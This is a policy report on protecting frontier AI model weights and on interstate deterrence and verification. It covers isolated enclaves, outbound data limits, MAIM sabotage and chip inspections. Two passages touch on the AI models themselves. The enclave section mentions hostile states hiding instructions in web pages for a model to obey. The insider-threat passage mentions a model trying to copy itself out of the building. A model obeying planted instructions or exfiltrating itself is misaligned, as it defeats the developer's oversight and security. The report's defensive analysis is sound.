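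**Staff.** The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Candidates fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the most sensitive jobs, investigators also interview candidates and their referees, and the company checks those employees again every 13 months. Only people at the top level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

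A private company can't search intelligence files or ask a foreign government about an applicant, so its vetting will be weaker than the government's. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without the government's help.

### An isolated zone for the weights

The draft divides a developer's computers into two parts. The larger, the SL5 network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites, including offices in a city, through encrypted lines. The network contains weight enclaves, small zones that hold the most sensitive models and whatever needs direct access to their weights, such as training, inference and research into how the model works internally.

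Each weight enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may link it directly to another enclave. Its computers run only programs that the developer has tested and signed in advance, so researchers can't try out commands there. Research would be very slow if it all worked this way, so Thiergart and colleagues let the model propose experiments from inside the enclave, but the experiments run outside it, on confined machines in the wider SL5 network.

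The developer must hold information from outside in a separate area until it has screened it. A hostile state might hide instructions in a web page or code, hoping that a model will later read and obey them. Nobody can yet reliably detect such instructions if a skilled attacker wrote them. The draft requires screening anyway, in the hope that research will improve it.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave over its outgoing line. Software cannot raise the limit, so it holds even if an attacker controls every computer inside. Anything too big for the line has to be carried on an encrypted disk, under guard. The rules for disks matter at least as much as the limit on the line, because a pocket-sized drive could hold all of a model's weights.

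### The arithmetic of outbound data limits

A model with 10¹² weights at one byte each is a file of 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it at 10 megabits a second takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 93 days.

The same line has to carry the model's useful output, most of which is text and takes up very little space. If a token averages four one-byte characters, it needs 32 bits.

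| Limit on outbound data | Time to send the weights | Tokens a second the line can carry | Copies of the model that can write at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 312,500 | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 31,250 | 625 |
| 0.25 megabits a second | 370 days | 7,800 | 156 |

These times assume that the thief has the whole line to himself. He would actually have to share it with the real traffic or displace it, which someone might notice. A slower line also gives the developer more time to catch him. If security staff had a 2% chance each day of spotting the theft, they would catch a nine-day theft 17% of the time and a 93-day theft 85% of the time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) finds that compressing the weights can shorten the transfer, so a developer needs a lower limit than this table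 suggests.

A limit of 1 megabit seems tolerable for a developer that uses its model only for research, because the model's long reasoning can stay inside the enclave and only its conclusions need to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this approach, along with combining results before sending them out.

A public service would need more bandwidth than a 10-megabit line provides. At Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 tokens a second, a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips would exceed that limit, and a thousand such racks would need about 13 gigabits a second. A thief who could use all of that bandwidth could send out the weights in about ten minutes. RAND's experts argued fiercely about output limits, perhaps because each side could be right about a different kind of deployment. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and almost no burden, while others thought they would be a crippling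 burden with no benefit.

The method also depends on the weights being much larger than any data that has to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't protect small secrets. At 3,000 characters a page, the 2,000 pages that Ding took from Google would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second line in 48 seconds. Model answers that a rival could use for distillation would also get through.

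Isolating a model need not rule out using it for defence. A 1-megabit-per-second line could send out reports on all 26,153 findings in Anthropic's Glasswing ledger in about 70 minutes, assuming 20,000 characters per report. Glasswing's partners could use the model themselves, but with an isolated model, defenders would have to send their code in for screening and wait for the results. That would be slower, but strangers could no longer get access through an outside vendor, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview in April.

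### What the draft leaves open

The draft sets no figure for the outbound limit, because the right figure depends on the model's size and how long a delay the developer wants. It also doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or just its own rack.

A harder problem is training across several sites. Developers increasingly want to use distant data centres for a single training run, and the chips in a run normally exchange updates every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that encryption can protect a long-distance line against one of the most capable states, even if the data passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. If it can't, the updates would have to go by courier. A daily exchange of disks might suit some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated attempts at a task, but they call this speculative.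 A developer might have to train in one place.

The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify that its buildings meet the rules. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such a certificate means much, which is a fair question because the chief's employer would save a lot of money from a lenient inspection. They haven't decided how to vet foreign staff or how closely the company may monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Both questions matter because much of the industry is in California and employs people from all over the world.

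Thiergart and colleagues also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider threat. Many of the same barriers would stop it, but this version contains no measures designed specifically for it.

### Secure weight modules

RAND recommends developing something for AI similar to the hardware security modules in which banks keep their most important cryptographic keys. A module can sign a payment with the key but has no command for releasing the key, and it erases the key if someone tries to open the case.

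A secure weight module would hold a model's weights and never release them in readable form. The weights would arrive encrypted, and only the module would have the key. Users could send prompts and receive answers, but the module would offer no way to request the weights, so even a dishonest administrator could not copy them, whereas an output limit only slows copying.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked a panel of experts to rank proposals for the whole field. The module ranked eighth for importance, and confidential computing, a related technique that is already partly available, ranked fourth. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in ordinary memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the natural next step, though they did not think it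 was ready for large-scale use.

Neither proposal is among the panel's ten most cost-effective, which are mostly cheaper measures such as shared guidance and incident response plans. This is because a bank's module only has to protect a key of a few hundred bits and do a small calculation with it, while a module for a frontier model has to contain a trillion weights and the chips to run them. That might mean sealing a whole rack, with its power and cooling, while still being able to repair it.

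Training is harder still, because the weights change constantly during a run and developers regularly save copies, known as checkpoints, so that they can restart after a fault. Researchers also want to look inside the model. Each of these functions needs its own way into the module, which an attacker can study. The module therefore seems best suited to a finished model that only has to answer questions, while a thief may prefer one at the end of pre-training. The module also can't stop distillation, because it has to give out answers.

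### Where developers stand

Developers publish too little about their security for outsiders to place them confidently on RAND's scale. They have good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but this also makes it hard to tell weak security efforts from strong ones.

The companies' public commitments only partly show how secure they are, because a company can do more than it promises. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, reviewed the commitments in force in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2, which isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had promised no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

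Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter standard for Claude Opus 4 that included early limits on outbound data. The standard was meant to protect against criminals and other non-state groups, but not determined states or sophisticated insiders. That makes it narrower than SL3, which is supposed to cover insiders in general. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement on SL5 to show that one company can't achieve some safeguards alone.

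RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that anyone trying would probably need help from the national security community. The Institute for Security and Technology also puts current best practice below SL5. It thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably be automating AI research before any developer reaches that level. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the draft standard, which shows that the companies take the problem seriously but doesn't commit them to anything.

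These outside estimates are less independent of each other than they seem. Nevo is also a senior author of Gekker and colleagues' paper. Three of its other authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and one of them, Dan Lahav, also worked on RAND's report. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from their recommendations, and they had reviewers check for bias. These ties don't make the estimates wrong, but the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

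### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all have rules that bear on weight security. None of them names a security level.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models. They must follow it and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights, even by a foreign state, counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

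New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper, requiring developers of the most capable general models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group, a threshold about three times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, spells out the duty. Signatories must state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders, and report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

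Developers still mostly have to make their own case for what counts as adequate security, which the regulator can then dispute. A company with SL3 security could probably make a decent case, unless it is expected to stop attacks by a state.

### Who pays and who loses

Security takes the developer's money and time, but a theft also hurts many other people. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a company's AI for use in a future war. The weakness would not affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to spend much on finding it.

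Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. Better security would cost $2 billion a year and cut the annual chance of theft from 20% to 10%. It would save the developer an average of only $0.5 billion a year, so the developer won't buy it. But it would save the developer and everyone else a combined average of $5 billion a year, two and a half times what it costs.

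Competition makes this worse. A developer might accept spending the $2 billion but not a three-month delay, if its rivals would use that time to take its customers. Even if all the developers wanted everyone to be secure, whichever one went first would lose customers to the others.

As models improve, the gap between a developer's loss from theft and society's loss may shrink. A developer that earns most of its money by selling access can survive the theft of one model. A developer whose main asset is an AI system that can do AI research, and that nobody else has, would lose much more and so have a stronger reason to pay for security. But its loss would still not include harm to others, such as hospitals attacked with the stolen model.

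### Public money, shared standards and legal duties

Nevo wants the US government to pay for much of the work. His plan includes research on secure chips and software, and regular mock attacks by the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command. The government would eventually also own full-scale SL5 data centres, which private partners would help to run and which alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. He argues that creating the security tools need not slow AI developers down, because they could leave the tools unused until a model was dangerous enough to need them.

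That would deal with costs that no company can justify alone. But taxpayers may wonder why they should pay for security at a company as rich as Anthropic. The tools also protect nothing until they are used, and a company that has to choose between security and speed will be tempted to delay using them. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run models but can't do pre-training, which would leave models exposed while developers were still training them.

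Government ownership also brings back the problem of seizure. A developer that keeps its weights in a federal building protects them well against theft by China, but hardly at all against seizure by the US government. After the events of June 2026, Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to keep its weights there.

A shared standard costs less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most common security standards with what happens in a training centre, and finds that they were written for a different kind of building. They concentrate on traffic entering and leaving, but most of the traffic in a training centre runs between the chips, too fast for the usual inspection equipment. They also don't deal properly with checkpoints, each of which is a complete copy of the model at that stage of training. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific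 requirements to existing standards, as Thiergart and colleagues do, so that companies don't have to start again.

A common standard would let a customer, insurer or regulator compare two developers, but it can't make either developer adopt it. RAND also warns that detailed rules can lead a company to focus on the checklist instead of its own weak points. AI hardware also changes faster than standards bodies usually work.

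Of the three remedies, only legal duties bind every competitor in a country at once, so they are the best answer to developers' fear of going first. But an American developer held to SL4 would still be racing Chinese developers under different rules. Nobody yet knows how to achieve SL5 either, so a law that required it immediately would amount to a ban on developing the models it covered.

Making developers pay for the damage after a theft is less simple than it sounds. It would put the whole $50 billion on the company that could have prevented the loss, but a court would have to trace an attack to a stolen model, perhaps years later and through a foreign intelligence service. If the damage were large enough, the developer couldn't pay for it anyway.

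The remedies work better in combination. A law could require a higher security level once a model passes some test of dangerous ability, a shared standard could define that level, and public money could fund the parts that no company can buy. The buildings and chips would have to exist before a model passes the test. Otherwise, the government would have to either waive the rule or halt the developer.

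### Whether any firm would accept isolation

Sceptics say that no company would ever accept security that could keep out a state, and they have good reasons. RAND doesn't think a developer can use products available today to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state, and nearly all of the developers' customers reach them over the internet. At the upper levels, RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity and company culture. Some wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought that neither necessary nor feasible.

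RAND also defines SL5 modestly, as a system that someone could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority operations, so a company could make all these sacrifices and still have its weights stolen.

The claim is too strong if it covers every model a company has. Under the draft standard, most researchers would work outside the enclaves, where they could try out new code fairly freely. Other industries accept similar conditions when the customer insists, and defence contractors have worked in windowless rooms for decades. A developer could also isolate only its newest model, which it uses for research and doesn't sell. Rivals would most want to steal that model, and the developer would lose the most if they did. Such a developer might accept the enclave out of self-interest, at least if its main competitors did the same. Some people would prefer that it deliberately stop short of SL5 to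 avoid alarming rival states.

The company would still have to run its public models on machines that customers can reach, so those models would have weaker protection than the model it kept for research.

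## Proposals between states: threatened sabotage and verified limits

A developer that moves its newest model into a sealed building protects it from spies but also hides it from governments that fear what it might do. Those governments can threaten to sabotage the project, or they can negotiate limits that each side can verify. Researchers have proposed detailed versions of both approaches, but most have not been implemented.

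### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known system of threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and expect to survive the reply. Hendrycks and colleagues think a similar stand-off may soon exist over superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Their argument has four steps:

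- A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, so rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival.
- Rivals could see it coming, because it would need enormous data centres and because most developers guard their secrets badly.
- Rivals could disable it, by methods ranging from hidden tampering to missiles.
- Every state would know this, so none would make the attempt.

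A state would normally start with the mildest method and give its rival a chance to back down. Covert sabotage would come before open cyberattacks, which would come before strikes on data centres. Attacks on targets unrelated to AI are at the top of this escalation ladder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the same arrangement as one of several possible futures, and also includes poisoning a rival's models and destroying its chip supply among the methods.

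Under MAIM, states threaten to stop an AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks on AI projects. They say states already have the means and motive to threaten such projects. They suggest ways to make the situation less volatile, such as talks about what would trigger an attack, inspections, and building data centres far from cities.

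### Whether a lead would be decisive

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of how AI could upset nuclear deterrence. States put nuclear missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030, the world would have a century's worth of progress by 2040, and submarines that navies are building now might no longer be hard to find. The first state to have such sensors could threaten its rival's submarines while its own stayed safe.

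Critics doubt that anyone would keep a lead for long. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thought China was only about six months behind and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

Those comparisons come from a period when people still did most AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all of it. If the leader's research then ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower that figure, but a gap that looks small today could still become much larger.

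Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found no agreement about how powerful AI will affect the balance of power. That uncertainty weakens MAIM in practice, because a government that is only half convinced that AI will change the balance of power may not risk a war by sabotaging a rival's project.

### What a rival can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed advances. American analysts might see China buying chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less hardware than its American competitors, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025.

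Even a good intelligence agency would raise many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that the agency detects 90% of real attempts but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. It would raise a correct alarm in 4.5% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about two alarms in three would be false, and a government that attacked at the first alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

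Arnold expects the work to be spread over many laboratories and sites, and progress to come in bursts that leave little time to react. A state might also put out false information to make its AI look weaker than it is. Spying on a project to gauge its progress is also very close to stealing from it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can detect the crossing, which may require the inspections. It could instead threaten another target, such as the rival's ordinary AI services, but that would be much harder to defend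 as self-protection.

### Where the line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja draw their clearest red line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. They expect the recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and stop it.

But a developer could get there gradually. Suppose AI does 30% of a company's research one year, 50% the next and 80% the year after. No single step looks like a reason to bomb a data centre, and the company itself may not know when it has crossed the line. Abecassis adds that developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and that they often make it more capable after training by giving it better tools. From outside, AI systems doing research might look much like a popular programming assistant, because both consist of many copies of a model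 writing code.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Governments could also explain their positions in regular talks, and use mild sabotage as a warning if talks failed.

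The comparison with cyberattacks helps them less than it might seem. A state knows when it is attacking a power grid and can decide not to, but it has no such clear choice when its companies are automating their research a little more each month.

### What survives an attack

A developer that loses a data centre can load a spare copy of the weights onto other chips and continue. If a saboteur secretly spoils a training run, engineers can go back to a version saved before the damage and lose only the work done since.

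The lasting damage is to the chips. A project with five equal data centres that loses one keeps 80% of its computing power, so its remaining work takes 25% longer. If it loses four, the work takes five times as long. Abecassis doubts that a cyberattack could do damage on that scale, because data centres use different equipment and the operators could cut the power as soon as they noticed. He says Stuxnet affected 11% of centrifuges. If an attack destroyed the same share of a project's chips, the remaining work would take about 12% longer.

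He also reports that players in tabletop exercises about superintelligence often had the United States and China sabotage each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped in the games he had seen, even with unrestricted hacking or missile strikes. A few games are weak evidence, but MAIM's supporters have no better test to offer in response.

A delay may be too small a penalty to deter anyone. Let V be what a state gains by completing its project, C what it loses if rivals wreck the project, and p the chance that they succeed. Going ahead is worth (1 − p)V − pC, so the threat deters only if

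p > V / (V + C)

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that C is small, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or goes ahead and suffers an attack. With V = 100 and C = 10, rivals would need a 91% chance of success to deter the state. If they also threatened its power stations and ports, C might rise to 100 and a 50% chance would be enough, but they would be threatening a much wider war.

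Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres. It might avoid the riskiest methods if those were most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored several warnings, other governments would have better evidence of its intentions. They also point out that the chip supply chain is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years, which would make a wrecked data centre very hard to replace.

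### Whether an attack would lead to war

Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation against the risk of American dominance, and might decide to do nothing. If American leaders expected China to hold back, the threat of sabotage would not restrain them.

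Arnold describes how fear could also lead to a spiral in which each government tries to attack first because it expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if better security made projects very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that attacks could escalate, but blame the race itself. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world has already done something close to an act of war, and that other governments will come to see it that way. Opinion may change as they expect, but training a large model is currently a normal commercial activity, so the first state to bomb a data centre would look like the aggressor.

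An attack on a data centre might also lead the developer to move its work somewhere harder to find. Iraq reacted similarly after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, responding with a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium.

### Why the authors of MAIM would leave models exposed to states

Most proposals for protecting weights treat the leading intelligence agencies as the attackers who matter most. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep models away from criminals, terrorists and disloyal employees, which is roughly the aim of RAND's SL3. They consider it implausible that a developer could keep out a superpower.

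MAIM depends on each side being able to see and damage the other's projects, so a developer that shut out every foreign spy would remove part of what restrains its own government. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The threat of sabotage would not deter terrorists, because they have no data centres of their own to lose.

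Security measures against criminals tend to obstruct states too. Vetting employees and limiting the number of copies of the weights will hinder a Chinese or American agent as well as a criminal gang. A state that got the weights might then lose them to criminals, particularly if it guarded them less well than the original owner.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take nearly the opposite view. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and a rival would have less reason to try one. They too draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to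 threats of preventive war.

Resilience would help calm a rival that fears losing its own project, but it would do little for one that fears the other side's project, because a resilient American industry could still build superintelligence whatever China did. That is presumably why Mazarr adds restraint. The two papers and the earlier RAND commentary share authors, so they are closer to one line of thought than three separate objections.

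### Theft and sabotage compared

A state that is falling behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage the leader's project. Theft and sabotage have different consequences, but either would narrow the gap. For that reason, stealing weights is arguably a kind of MAIM attack, according to a reply defending MAIM that was posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article.

Suppose the leader would build a dangerously powerful system in 12 months and the follower in 18. Stealing the leader's current model would save the follower four months, and sabotage would delay the leader by four.

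| What the follower does | Leader finishes | Follower finishes | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 12 | Month 18 | Leader, by 6 months |
| Steals the weights | Month 12 | Month 14 | Leader, by 2 months |
| Sabotages the project | Month 16 | Month 18 | Leader, by 2 months |
| Does both | Month 16 | Month 14 | Follower, by 2 months |

In this example, theft and sabotage leave the same gap, but sabotage delays the first dangerous system by four months, while theft causes no delay and brings a second state close to having one. Someone who fears American or Chinese dominance might be content with either, but anyone who fears that any developer would lose control of such a system should much prefer the delay.

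The last row shows why a leader would find it hard to tolerate sabotage even if it accepted the logic of MAIM. A rival that wrecks the leader's data centre after copying its weights has made its own bid for dominance, and the leader may not know whether the weights were copied.

Theft is also easier to hide and deny, and it destroys nothing, so it is less likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On that view, perfect security at OpenAI or Anthropic could make the world more dangerous. This is speculative, and a government would need to be very frightened of AI to start a war with a nuclear power over it. Still, the possibility of war adds to the argument that security raises the stake in winning, which was based on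 the assumption that a loser could only lose the race.

### Limits that both sides can check

Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect threats alone to be enough forever. They hope that states which can already see and damage each other's projects will come to prefer formal limits with inspections. Abecassis would start with limits and apply them at a much earlier stage. They would cover the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders can observe these far more easily than a model's abilities.

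The main cooperative proposals ask states to reveal different things.

| Proposal | What others could verify | What a state could hide | Secrets at risk | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips and inspected data centres | Number, owner and location of chips | Unregistered chips, small sites | Where military data centres are and how big | Nuclear inspectors do similar work; no AI treaty uses it |
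| Checks on what clusters run | Size and type of each job | Work on undeclared chips, research disguised as ordinary use | Training methods, weights, customers' data | Many parts not yet built or properly tested |
| Shared access | Whether partners get the promised service | A better model kept back | Partners' questions, which the host may read | Companies do it by contract |
| Joint project | Work inside the project | A national project outside it | Almost everything, through departing staff | Precedents in physics and uranium enrichment |

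### Declared chips and a cap on training

In November 2025, MIRI published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and put it where inspectors could watch it. The draft would forbid a repeat of DeepSeek-V3's training run, which finished in 2024 and used over three times as many operations as the cap allows.

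The 16-chip limit makes sense as a way to stop cheating on the cap. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, 16 of them would need nearly six years to perform 10²⁴ operations. About 300 would need less than four months, so inspectors would have to find quite small clusters.

That would be difficult because so many chips already exist. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States alone has more than five million AI processors. A registry that accounted for 99.99% of them would still miss 500, more than enough for a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be harder to hide. It would occupy about 30,000 chips for four months and draw roughly 40 megawatts, which satellites and power records could help reveal. Inspectors could be fairly confident of detecting frontier-sized projects, but much less confident of detecting runs just above the cap. Chip location checks would help with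 registered chips but could not find undeclared ones.

As methods improved, developers would need fewer operations for the same result, so small training runs would matter more. The draft would therefore also ban some AI research. Research is harder to monitor than chips, so enforcing this ban would depend on interviews, informers and spying. MIRI acknowledges that advances in AI could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it did not exist when it published the draft.

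Declaring data centres would also give each side a list of targets. Supporters of MAIM might welcome that, but a defence ministry would probably want exemptions for its own sites. An exempt site would be the obvious place to hide a forbidden project. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

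A state could also keep to the treaty until it was ready to leave. A country with 100,000 declared H100s could expel the inspectors and perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. The other parties would have that long to respond, and a protest would not be enough. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that states in such an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. So a treaty would not remove the threat of sabotage, but it would make it clearer who had broken the rules and when.

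### Checking what a cluster is doing

Counting chips shows a data centre's capacity but not how it is being used. In the technical review *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could eventually check large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A state would have to defeat all six to cheat without risking detection.

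A monitoring device might sit on the cables between the chips and record the data passing along them in encrypted form. The data centre's owner would declare what job the chips were doing in each hour. An inspector would then pick some hours at random and have a separate set of trusted chips repeat the declared calculations. If the results did not match the recording, the original chips had been running something else.

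Suppose a cluster secretly spends 10% of its hours on forbidden work. Rerunning the work from 30 randomly chosen hours would catch it 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Three months contain about 2,160 hours, so over that period the check would need less than 2% as much computing as the cluster itself.

The method has gaps. The device records only the traffic on cables it is attached to, and inspectors have to allow some error because chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. Forbidden work may also look like permitted work. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is spent having the model attempt tasks, which resembles ordinary use. Inspectors could confirm that a cluster was running a declared coding model without learning whether its code was for a customer's website or for the model's successor. An intelligence recursion might therefore pass a check designed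 to find large training runs.

The trusted chips would also need the model's weights to repeat its calculations, so the weights could be stolen from the checking site too. Both sides could guard that site and let only a yes or a no leave it. One answer a day for ten years would total about 3,650 bits, while the weights of a large model take up trillions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect sites and report only whether they complied, but both sides would have to trust the inspecting system and everyone who trained it.

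Baker and colleagues say that many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat. A government that wanted such a system in an emergency could therefore not buy one ready-made.

### Sharing access and benefits

A state that can use a rival's model has less reason to steal it. Abecassis lists promises to share benefits as one thing that could make threats less necessary.

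Suppose a model's weights are worth 100 to a follower, and an attempted theft has a 50% chance of success. If the follower has no access to the model, an attempt is worth 50 on average. Now suppose the leader offers access worth 70, but withdraws that access if it detects a failed theft. A successful theft then gains the follower only 30. If the theft fails, the leader detects it 60% of the time, in which case the follower loses access worth 70. On average, an attempt gains the follower 15 and loses it 21, so the follower is better off accepting the offer and not attempting theft.

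The offer of access has to be reliable. If the follower thinks there is an even chance that the leader will withdraw access anyway, the access is worth only 35 and the same attempt gains 22 on average. When Washington offers a government access to an American model, that government will remember the June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in one evening.

Companies already share access to models without a treaty. Project Glasswing shows that a developer can share a dangerous model's benefits across many countries without handing over the weights, though the reported access through an outside vendor suggests that people the developer did not choose may benefit too. Sharing with a geopolitical rival would be much harder, because the host would often be most reluctant to grant the access the rival most wanted. The rival would also have to send its questions to the host's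 servers, and those questions might reveal weaknesses in its own networks.

Sharing money or medicines would avoid some of these problems. A state could promise others a share of its AI industry's profits, or free use of any drugs that AI helped to discover. Those promises would not reassure a government that mainly feared military defeat.

### A joint international project

The most ambitious proposal is for several states to build frontier AI together. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that deterrence will eventually give way to something like this, with states supervising development and sharing the results. Members would have their own staff on site, so they would not have to guess what the project was doing.

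The members would have to prevent the host country from taking everything. They could encrypt the weights and divide the key among, say, five governments so that at least three had to agree before anyone could use it. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and it runs on chips in some country's territory. Secure weight modules might help if anyone could build them at that scale. Otherwise the host could send in soldiers while the model was running, and the other members would have to rely on threats against the host or on spare data centres elsewhere.

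Members' staff would also learn how to build the model. In the 1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch supplier of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Urenco still exists and works well as a business, so a joint project can survive a serious theft, but its members could not take back the knowledge Pakistan had gained.

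A joint project would be of little use if its members kept better projects at home, so it would need the same chip counts and inspections as a treaty that only capped training. States might still accept it more readily than such a treaty, because they would get something in return for stopping their own work.

States would also find it hard to agree on who makes concessions first. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but would give up its own bombs only after inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed. A country leading in AI would probably want to keep its lead until it trusted the inspections, while a country behind would see little reason to open its data centres to inspectors while the leader kept that lead.

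### What governments and companies have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to discuss AI more than to limit it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not restrict AI development, and neither side can verify that the other is following it.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announcement created a place to discuss limits but didn't set any, and the next exchange was due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The difference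 in name may matter little, but if China doesn't accept superintelligence as the subject, the two countries are some way from agreeing on a red line for it.

Developers have gone a little further on letting outsiders in. When Amodei called for slower development in September, he also proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Such evaluators might give governments some practice in inspecting a laboratory without spreading its secrets. They would not reassure Beijing unless it had a say in choosing them. The arrangement is also voluntary, so either company can end it at any time.

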